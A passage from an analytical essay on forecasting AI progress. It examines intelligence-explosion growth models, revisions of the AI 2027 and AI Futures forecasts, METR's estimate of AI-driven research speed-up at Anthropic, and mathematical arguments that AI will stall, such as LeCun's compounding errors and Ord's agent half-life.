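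An explosion still depends on r being above 1, but the randomness makes its timing vary. How much it varies depends on the size of the individual improvements.

| Each improvement multiplies A by | Average date of singularity | 90% range | Average date of detection | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 1.1 | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
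| 2 | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 10 | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

The last two columns show how late an observer would recognise the explosion. Li and colleagues imagined someone who sees every improvement as it arrives, knows the starting rate, and knows exactly how much acceleration to look for. This observer has to decide whether progress is steady or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case. If each improvement raises A by 1%, the observer needs 130 improvements, and most of the time before the explosion is still left. If each improvement doubles A, the observer needs nine, and by then progress is already more than ten times as fast as at the start.

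Real observers know much less than this. They see model releases and published papers rather than every improvement, and they don't know the starting rate or the size of the acceleration. But they may have other evidence, such as company records of how much research AI does. There is also evidence that AI software has improved mostly through many small changes, which would put it near the top of the table, where observers get more warning.

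Waiting doesn't make the forecast much more precise either. If each improvement doubles A, the 90% range for the time left is always about 2.1 to 7.1 times the current expected doubling time. As the doublings get shorter, the range shrinks in months but not as a proportion of the time left. Li and colleagues calculate that a government that needs twelve months to respond, and wants a 95% chance of being ready, must start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. Chan and colleagues' example starts at 4.5 months, so in that version of the model the government wouldn't have a 95% chance of being ready even if it started on the first day.

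All of these figures were calculated as if r were known. When Li and colleagues let it vary over a range matching one of the 90% intervals above, the chance of any explosion was 74%. If one did happen, the median wait was 17 months, but there was a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. The average wait was infinite because the time to a singularity is proportional to 1/(r − 1), which has no upper limit as r approaches 1 from above. Such a model therefore can't give an expected date.

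### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that people who predict an intelligence explosion have not given enough support for their assumptions. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad addresses the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. That requires growth to stay very fast over a huge range, and Thorstad argues that such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence.

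One model Thorstad criticises is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom supported it by supposing that computers had doubled in capability every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad sees the same pattern in drug research, where a billion dollars produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

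This refutes Bostrom's supposition, but it doesn't show that an explosion is impossible. The standard equation already includes diminishing returns, through β, and an explosion depends on whether a growing workforce can overcome them. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled only about four times. These figures give a λ/β of about 5, far above the threshold. The figure for researchers alone would be lower, because the measure of effort includes spending on equipment. Still, there can be plenty of room for acceleration even when research gets 18 times harder.

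Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reply that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. The limit rises to a hundredfold speed-up at 99% automation and a thousandfold at 99.9%. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. But their reply depends on the remaining tasks being automated one after another, and Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

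Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. This argument is open to Lewis's objection that AI capability has no interval scale. As Ord explains, a chess rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Models of efficiency avoid the problem by predicting a larger workforce instead of a smarter one. But, as Ho and Whitfill remark, infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would have little effect on the world.

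Thorstad's most persuasive point is that growth can be fast now without staying fast. World population grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and under a famous 1960 equation it would have become infinite in 2026, but growth slowed. Ord reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics, arguing that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or exclude a singularity, because whether a process has one depends on f(A) over its whole range. Chan and colleagues accept that λ/β must eventually fall below 1, but don't know how much progress is possible before it does.

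How much this matters depends on the forecast. For AI to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, the returns have to hold far beyond anything we have observed, and Thorstad is right that nobody has shown they will. A tenfold speed-up needs only nine doublings of software efficiency, a factor of about 500. Efficiency has tripled each year over the past decade, a total improvement of almost 60,000-fold, so a further factor of 500 would be extraordinary only for how quickly it happened. Ho and Whitfill point out that Jones wrote the equation for economies in which research inputs grow by a few per cent a year, while an explosion would multiply them by orders of magnitude within a few years.

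### What mechanism adds and what it borrows

Extending a trend line gives a forecast of continued growth, but no reason why growth should speed up or what would stop it. The feedback equation includes such reasons, and people can test them separately from the date it forecasts. For instance, Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers computing budgets of different sizes and measuring how many useful innovations each group finds. The result would show how much the need to run experiments slows research, years before anyone could check a forecast for the 2030s.

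A model of cause and effect also makes predictions besides its main forecast. In Chan and colleagues' example, the first three doublings after full automation should take about 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months, whereas on a steady trend each would take 4.5. Ord expects growth to accelerate while AI shortens the research loop, become exponential again at a much higher rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off. If that is right, companies' generation times should indicate when the acceleration is about to end, and Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report them.

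Researchers can also use the equation to work out what would happen if people intervened, which they can't do with a fitted line. Li and colleagues considered moving some of the automated workforce from improving AI to other work, such as safety. Moving a constant share only delays the singularity. For growth to be exponential instead, the share has to rise as AI improves, to 47% when AI is ten times as capable as today and 85% when it is a thousand times as capable.

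But every number in these answers comes from the present or the recent past. The estimates of λ/β come from years when people did nearly all the research and computing power grew quickly, while the forecast is for a period when AI does the research and computing power hardly grows. The equation assumes λ and β stay constant through that change. Larger simulations such as the AI Futures Model have more parts, each of which also needs a value.

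Even the starting date relies on a trend. The 17 months begin only when AI has taken over all AI research, and the equation doesn't give that date. Chan and colleagues extend the trend in METR's time horizons to suggest that AI may be able to carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

The mechanism therefore matters most for the forecasts that are hardest to check. Suppose, for illustration, that time horizons followed Chan and colleagues' pattern from November 2026, starting at 27 hours, with the first doubling taking 3.6 months and each later one taking 76% as long as the one before. Models would reach one-month tasks in July 2027, compared with September if the doubling time stayed constant. They would reach year-long tasks at the end of 2027 instead of in autumn 2028, and the horizon would become infinite in early 2028.

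## What do the revisions of the AI 2027 model show?

The revisions show that the forecasters have corrected real mistakes, but their model's predicted dates still depend heavily on the latest few months of data. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has kept an unusually full public record since April 2025, including its code, its parameters and each author's own dates, so outsiders can see what changed at each revision and why.

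### The April 2025 model

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. None of its authors had 2027 as their median date for this, but they argued that it was plausible and supported their argument with a simulation of when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. In June 2025, titotal, a computational physicist, published the most detailed criticism of the simulation, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*.

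The simulation had two methods. One started from METR's time horizon at 80% success, which was 15 minutes, and extended it, with a first doubling of 4.5 months, until it reached the length each forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland chose ten years of human work, and Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half. Each gave roughly 40% probability to exponential growth and 40% to superexponential growth, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. The simulation then added some months for the AI to become cheap, and shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up research along the way.

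The forecasters preferred the other method, "benchmarks and gaps". They first estimated when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering problems. They then added time for each remaining difference between the benchmark and the real job, such as larger codebases and slower feedback. No data showed how long these gaps would take to close, so they had to estimate each one by judgment.

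### What titotal objected to

titotal's main target was the superexponential curve. If H₀ is the starting horizon, T the first doubling time and α the fraction by which each doubling shortens, the horizon after time t is

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The bracket reaches zero when t = T/α, and the horizon becomes infinite. With T at 4.5 months and α at 0.1, this happens after 45 months, no matter how weak the AI is at the start or how long a horizon the job requires.

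The curve therefore makes the forecasters' other choices matter much less than they seem to. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, raising the threshold from a month and a half of work to ten years adds 28 months to the wait, but on the 10% curve the same change adds less than eight. When a Reddit user replaced the starting horizon of 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

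Despite this, the simulation used exactly 10% and 15 minutes in every run. It varied the first doubling time but not the 10%, which set how far the curve departed from an exponential. titotal accepted that such a curve could be a fair approximation over a short period, and the model did switch to a different method once AI reached the threshold. But many curves grow faster than an exponential, and titotal saw no good evidence for this one.

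One of the authors' arguments was that companies now release models sooner after finishing them. titotal replied that this supports the opposite conclusion, because it means progress was slower than the release dates suggest. If a company releases two models 24 months apart, having finished the first 7 months before its release and the second 1 month before, it finished them 30 months apart. Lifland agreed to drop this argument.

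AI 2027 also argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. On the 10% curve, the later doubling should take about 60% as long as the earlier one. titotal doubted this even for people, since an amateur with tutorials might manage a week's job but a year's job needs someone with experience. He doubted it more for AI, which has far fewer examples of long tasks than of short ones to learn from. AI 2027's third argument was that progress sped up in 2024, but that could equally have been a one-time jump or a switch to a faster exponential.

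titotal also complained that the write-up misdescribed parts of the code, and that a graph the team had published showed a different curve from the model's. Lifland checked the critique for errors before publication, accepted some of its points and promised several changes to the write-up, while disagreeing on method and philosophy. A new version in June gave the 10% figure a range. titotal thought that most of the objections still applied.

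Later measurements favour titotal's view of the curve, but not of the starting doubling time. titotal wanted to use the long-run doubling time because the recent faster growth might be noise. But METR now estimates a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models since 2023, which is close to AI 2027's 4.5 months. For November 2026, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives an 80% horizon of 5.4 hours, and the 10% curve gives 12 hours. METR's 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about 7 hours, if success still falls with task length as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is closer to the forecast with a constant doubling time, though the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks.

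### One parameter, from 2028 to 2050

In December 2025 the group replaced the simulation with the AI Futures Model. In this model, AI first automates coding and then "research taste", the judgment of which experiments are worth running, and an intelligence explosion may follow. The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

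In the new model, computing power, human staff and AI labour together drive progress, in a feedback loop like the one in the standard growth equation. A fitted line leaves these causes out. But to predict when AI could take over coding, the model still converts effective compute into a time horizon and compares it with a threshold. The forecast therefore depends on how much harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last.

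This parameter is the old 10% figure in a new form. METR pointed out in its note on the limits of time horizons that there is little data on it, and that changing it alone can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. To see why the date moves so much in a simplified calculation, suppose the 80% horizon was 15 minutes in March 2025, the first doubling took 5.5 months, and an Automated Coder needs a horizon of three working years.

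| Each doubling takes | First three doublings | Three-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 14.9 months | October 2028 |
| 5% less | 15.7 months | January 2030 |
| the same | 16.5 months | November 2031 |
| 5% more | 17.3 months | late summer 2034 |
| 10% more | 18.2 months | December 2038 |

The full model also lets growth in computing power slow, which makes late dates even later. After three doublings, the top and bottom rows are only about three months apart. Errors of a factor of two are normal in a single model's horizon, and an error that size equals a whole doubling. So a forecaster would learn almost nothing about this parameter from the first year or so, though it determines whether the milestone comes in 2028 or ten years later.

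Making the assumption easy to change was still an improvement. The April 2025 write-up stated the 10% figure, but readers had to edit the code to try another. In the AI Futures Model, they can change the number on a web page and see the forecast date move by decades.

### The forecasts of 2026

Each AI Futures Project author starts from the model's output and adjusts it using their own judgment. The dates below are medians, except those for November.

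| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | | 2030 | | |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | | New model |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | | Faster growth in time horizons; Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 | Coding speed-up and revenue added as evidence |
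| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The milestones differ. Lifland calls the superhuman coder somewhat stronger than the Automated Coder. A Superhuman AI Researcher is much stronger than either, since a company would rather have it alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. The November row is therefore a bigger change than it appears from the dates alone. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish author, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

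*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April revision. METR had improved its task set, and new models had kept to the faster trend. Kokotajlo cut the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive.

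METR's data can show that horizons are doubling faster, but not that one year of work is enough. That last change, from three years to one, removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at Kokotajlo's new rate, which is roughly a third of the whole revision. This part of the revision came from a new opinion about what the horizon means, formed after seeing one model.

By August the authors themselves had lost confidence in this threshold. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said it was unclear what horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. It added two other ways to estimate the date. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other, which the authors preferred, uses "coding uplift", meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

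In the simplest version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, meaning engineers worked twice as fast with AI. The part of the uplift above 1 doubled every five months, and an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

This threshold is easier to defend than a horizon, but the starting point is harder to measure. A METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey had put the uplift at 4. Starting the model at 1.04 instead of 2 would move the date from May 2028 to spring 2030.

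The growth rate came partly from comparing that survey with an earlier one, in which uplift was 1.25. The part of uplift above 1 appeared to have grown twelvefold in seven months. Some of that growth may come from a difference in measurement, because the earlier figure was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one was a geometric mean. Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months was much more cautious than the two months that the surveys implied.

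The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people chose the parameters for all three. The AI Futures Project admitted that its authors might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters, although Lifland had already seen the output of the simple uplift model.

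In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also scored their AI 2027 scenario against events, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the group's estimate was 70–90%. The scenario's largest error concerned how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, and the speed-up of research was also well behind what it described. China had not merged its AI projects as in the scenario, and AI companies' security was weaker. Such scoring is weak evidence about 2030, but it shows which parts of the scenario are going wrong.

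### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published the evidence behind the November revision on 5 November 2026. From August to October, a small METR team had studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They examined data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that research had sped up by a factor of two since October 2025, with factors of 1.3 and 3 also plausible. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

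The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same index gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR gave two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, the later rise looks too steep and part of the acceleration is measurement error.

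METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought that causes other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025. The public can't check METR's reasons for crediting AI because, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), they are among the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

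Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that if AI made researchers faster, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, rather than training. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles progress, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 1.46. On this view, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

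How much AI speeds up progress depends on both the total increase in the rate of progress and the share of that increase AI caused. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate, so AI made it 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. Different values for the two figures give a wide range of answers.

| Overall speed-up | AI's effect if it caused 80% | AI's effect if it caused 50% |
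|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 (METR's central estimate) | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate is far above that range, but several other entries in the table are within or below it. So METR's finding would surprise only someone who accepts both its central speed-up estimate and its 80% figure.

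Calculations based on the same figures magnify this uncertainty. Cotra reasons that if software alone makes capabilities advance twice as fast, software must be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast, because capabilities also depend on other things. If labour and experiments matter equally, researchers must be getting roughly the square of that done, or up to nine times as much. Cotra raises this to about ten because easy ideas run out faster, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. But starting from METR's range of 1.3 to 3 instead of 2 gives anything from 2 to 25, before adjusting for easy ideas running out.

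Cotra also thinks Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which the company defines as twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, agreeing that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but finding it plausible that the models had already passed the company's early-warning threshold.

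### From under 4% to a forecast of 2027

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's parameters, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. On this measure, reality was now five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, though in August the research speed-up had been well behind it.

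All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Most of their methods are simple extrapolations.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
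|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research speed-up per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

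The methods in the last four rows continue a recent rate of change, which is what critics of mathematical forecasts complain about. They leave out any further acceleration as AI automates more research, so the authors have a reason to think the resulting dates are too late. But the methods rely heavily on data about one company, Anthropic, over a short period, and its staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. If Anthropic had an exceptional year, several of the methods would give dates that are too early at once.

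The top row comes from the full model. Lifland and colleagues kept its parameters and selected the simulated futures that agreed with METR's estimates. This is a sound way to use evidence, and it isn't possible with a fitted line. But such futures were very unlikely under the model, so the forecast comes from a small and unusual part of its output.

The result also depends on how strictly the simulated futures are selected. Suppose that out of 1,000 simulated futures, 40 have a speed-up of 1.7 and 300 have one of about 1.3, and that METR's actual report would be four times as likely in the faster futures. Weighting by that likelihood gives the faster futures 40 × 4 = 160, against 300 for the slower ones, so the slower futures keep nearly two-thirds of the probability. Selecting only the futures that match 1.7 would remove the slower ones altogether. The authors found that also requiring a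 speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 made the dates later, so the result depends on which measurements the model has to match.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. Mowshowitz also asks whether forecasters should react so strongly to the exact points on one graph, when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months. Six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

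Davidson became much more confident that AI will soon automate its own research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow. Reaching full automation quickly doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating once AI does all the research and computing power stays fixed.

### Google DeepMind's report

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and investment.

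Both accounts can be right, because the companies use different indices and may differ in how much research they hand over to AI. METR's figure of 1.4, which covers every developer's models, is also consistent with Anthropic having sped up more than its rivals. But DeepMind was reporting on itself. Its account also became less clear in late November, when Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

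DeepMind's steady progress counts less against the AI Futures forecast than it first appears to, because the Automated Coder milestone concerns the leading company, and one company can reach it while others progress at the same rate as before. DeepMind's report is better evidence against assuming that progress automatically accelerates once AI writes most of the code. Anyone who had based the November forecast on DeepMind's data instead of Anthropic's would have had little reason to change the date.

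### Learning, or following the data?

A forecaster who uses evidence well should be unable to predict the direction of the next revision, because the forecast should already include any foreseeable change. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates moved earlier at all three revisions in 2026. That is only slight evidence that they had been reacting too slowly, since three moves in the same direction happen by chance one time in four. Before those revisions, Lifland's date had also moved in the other direction, from 2030 to early 2032.

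Between January and August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved about two years earlier, or more than three months for each month of new evidence. The wide ranges published with the medians were a better guide to what the forecasters knew. In August, Lifland's 80% range for an Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050. Given those ranges, a date in 2027 would have been early but not astonishing.

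Lifland's adjustments show how hard it is to correct a model by judgment. For AI 2027, Lifland's simulation gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland chose 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. In August 2026, Lifland still thought the later date looked more accurate. Lifland therefore moved that month's forecast later too, though by less, but the next surprise was towards an earlier date.

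The revisions also show learning. The authors dropped a bad argument, gave a range for their most influential parameter, and looked for other evidence when they lost confidence in time horizons. They also stated a probability for AI-driven acceleration before METR measured it, so readers could see that the model did badly and the authors had a specific discrepancy to explain. A fitted line gives no probability for such an acceleration, so METR's finding could not have counted against it in the same way.

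But most of this learning has improved the model's account of the present. Its dates still depend on recent growth rates and on judgments about what AI must be able to do, and both have changed within months. The revisions therefore support the critics' doubts about any single date, particularly one several years away, but the model is still useful for working out which new measurements should change the forecast and by how much.

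The November forecast at least has a near deadline. If no Superhuman AI Researcher has appeared by the end of 2027, the forecast will have been too early, unless companies or governments have deliberately slowed progress. That exception may matter. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to improve its models more slowly. If the industry does, the forecast's main condition will fail, and the lack of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 will be little evidence of whether the model was right.

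## Do mathematical arguments that AI will stall have the same weakness?

Many arguments that AI will stall have the same weakness, and some have a worse form of it. Extending METR's trend line assumes that AI will keep improving at its past rate, while several well-known arguments for a stall assume that some number describing current models will stop improving altogether. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid, but new models soon passed its ceiling. Other sceptics start from a reason why AI should fail at long tasks or run short of something it needs, instead of fitting a curve, and we can check that reason separately from the forecast.

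### Errors that compound

The best-known argument comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. A large language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. LeCun supposes that each token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that the model never gets back. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

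If e is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens is almost never correct. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard's mathematics department, LeCun (2024) concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends heavily on e. If e is ten times smaller, the 1,000-token answer is correct 90% of the time. For small e, the chance of success falls to one half at a length of about 0.69/e, so halving the error rate doubles that length. If training halved the error rate every seven months, the length would double every seven months, which is the kind of trend METR reported. The formula is therefore compatible with exponential growth in what AI can do.

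LeCun knew that training reduces e. In a thread reprinted on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive LLMs always make mistakes"), he replies that training makes the problem smaller but cannot eliminate it. He is right that for any fixed e above zero, some answers are too long to be reliable. But without an estimate of e and how fast it is falling, nobody can say whether answers become unreliable after one page or many thousands.

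Miranda's *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and the model can't recover from them. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He also stated this assumption next to the formula in his slides for a 2025 seminar, as quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

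Whether the model can recover from mistakes makes the largest difference. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each step, and once wrong, a 1% chance at each step of noticing and repairing the mistake. Mistakes then last 100 steps on average. As the answer gets longer, the model's chance of being on track falls towards 0.01/(0.01 + 0.001) = 91%, but no lower. Without recovery, that chance would be 0.005% after 10,000 steps.

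The assumption that errors are independent can also be wrong in a way that favours LeCun. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models long sequences of simple steps and found that they made more mistakes when their context contained their earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before answering largely avoided it.

LeCun expected something like this second change, but in a different form. He told the podcast that a model spends the same computation on every token, whether the question is easy or impossible. He predicted that systems able to plan their answers would arrive within a few years, and that their blueprint would be "extremely different" from that of models at the time. OpenAI's o1 appeared six months later. It spends more computation on harder questions by writing out more reasoning, which it can reread and correct, but it still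 produces one token at a time.

### Seventeen million lines

LeCun's 2024 slides listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among the things these models are not good for. A slide on image generation included a prompt for a picture of a Harvard mathematician proving the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an intelligent robot. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

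Without checking, a model would need an error rate of about one in 25 million lines to have even a 50% chance of writing 17 million lines without a mistake. With a checker, it can be far less reliable. If each attempt at a line has a 90% chance of being right, the checker catches every error, and the model can try each line up to ten times, it will fail on a given line once in ten billion cases. The chance that it fails on at least one of the 17 million lines is 0.17%, and the retries add only 11% to the number of attempts.

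Real proofs are harder than this calculation implies, because it assumes that attempts are independent and that every step is provable. A checker can reject a bad line but can't provide a good strategy, and Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way. The number of steps isn't fixed either. Five days after the release, someone posted a version with 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length.

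A defender could argue that a model joined to a checker is the redesign LeCun asked for. If so, the formula shows why people should add checkers but gives no reason to expect a stall.

According to Brown University (2026), LeCun still said in April 2026 that AI needs a new approach, in which systems learn from images, video and other data to predict the results of their actions. His claim is about what a model can't learn from text, so a proof in pure mathematics is little evidence against it.

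### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea of compounding failure to METR's tasks. Ord proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. If T is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the time horizon as the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work therefore has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

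The model also predicts horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about three and a half years after the 50% horizon did. If they double every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues now estimate, the delay would be 22 months.

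Ord did not predict a stall, and pointed out that if the failure rate halves every seven months, these horizons all double in the same time. But *Agent economics a BOTEC on feasibility* based a sceptical argument on the model. An agent succeeds less often on longer tasks and so needs more attempts per success, which makes its cost rise exponentially with task length, while a person's cost rises in proportion to it. Suppose an attempt costs a tenth of what a person would charge, and checking the result is free. The agent is then cheaper only for tasks shorter than 3.3 half-lives, the length at which it needs ten attempts per success. Cutting its price by another factor of ten raises the limit only to 6.6 half-lives.

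So falling prices help surprisingly little, and the half-life matters most. According to the post, extending it will take a breakthrough in continual learning, meaning AI that keeps learning as it works, and some people think that is 5 to 20 years away. But METR has found that the half-life grew from about one hour to as much as 27, though on different tasks. That growth would raise the limit from 3.3 hours to 90.

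### What later data did to the half-life

The prediction for 80% success was somewhat too optimistic from the start. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, which Ord thought close enough to the prediction given the noise. Kwa and colleagues described 80% horizons as generally about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.18.

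In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton that used a more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

With k = 1 the failure rate is constant, and with k below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Every model had a k below 1, typically around 0.6, and the value for people was 0.37. The next table applies three curves to a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours. It assumes that METR's logistic curve is as steep as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

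| | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 6.8 hours |
| 99% horizon | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Success on tasks of 108 hours | 6% | 20% | 20% |

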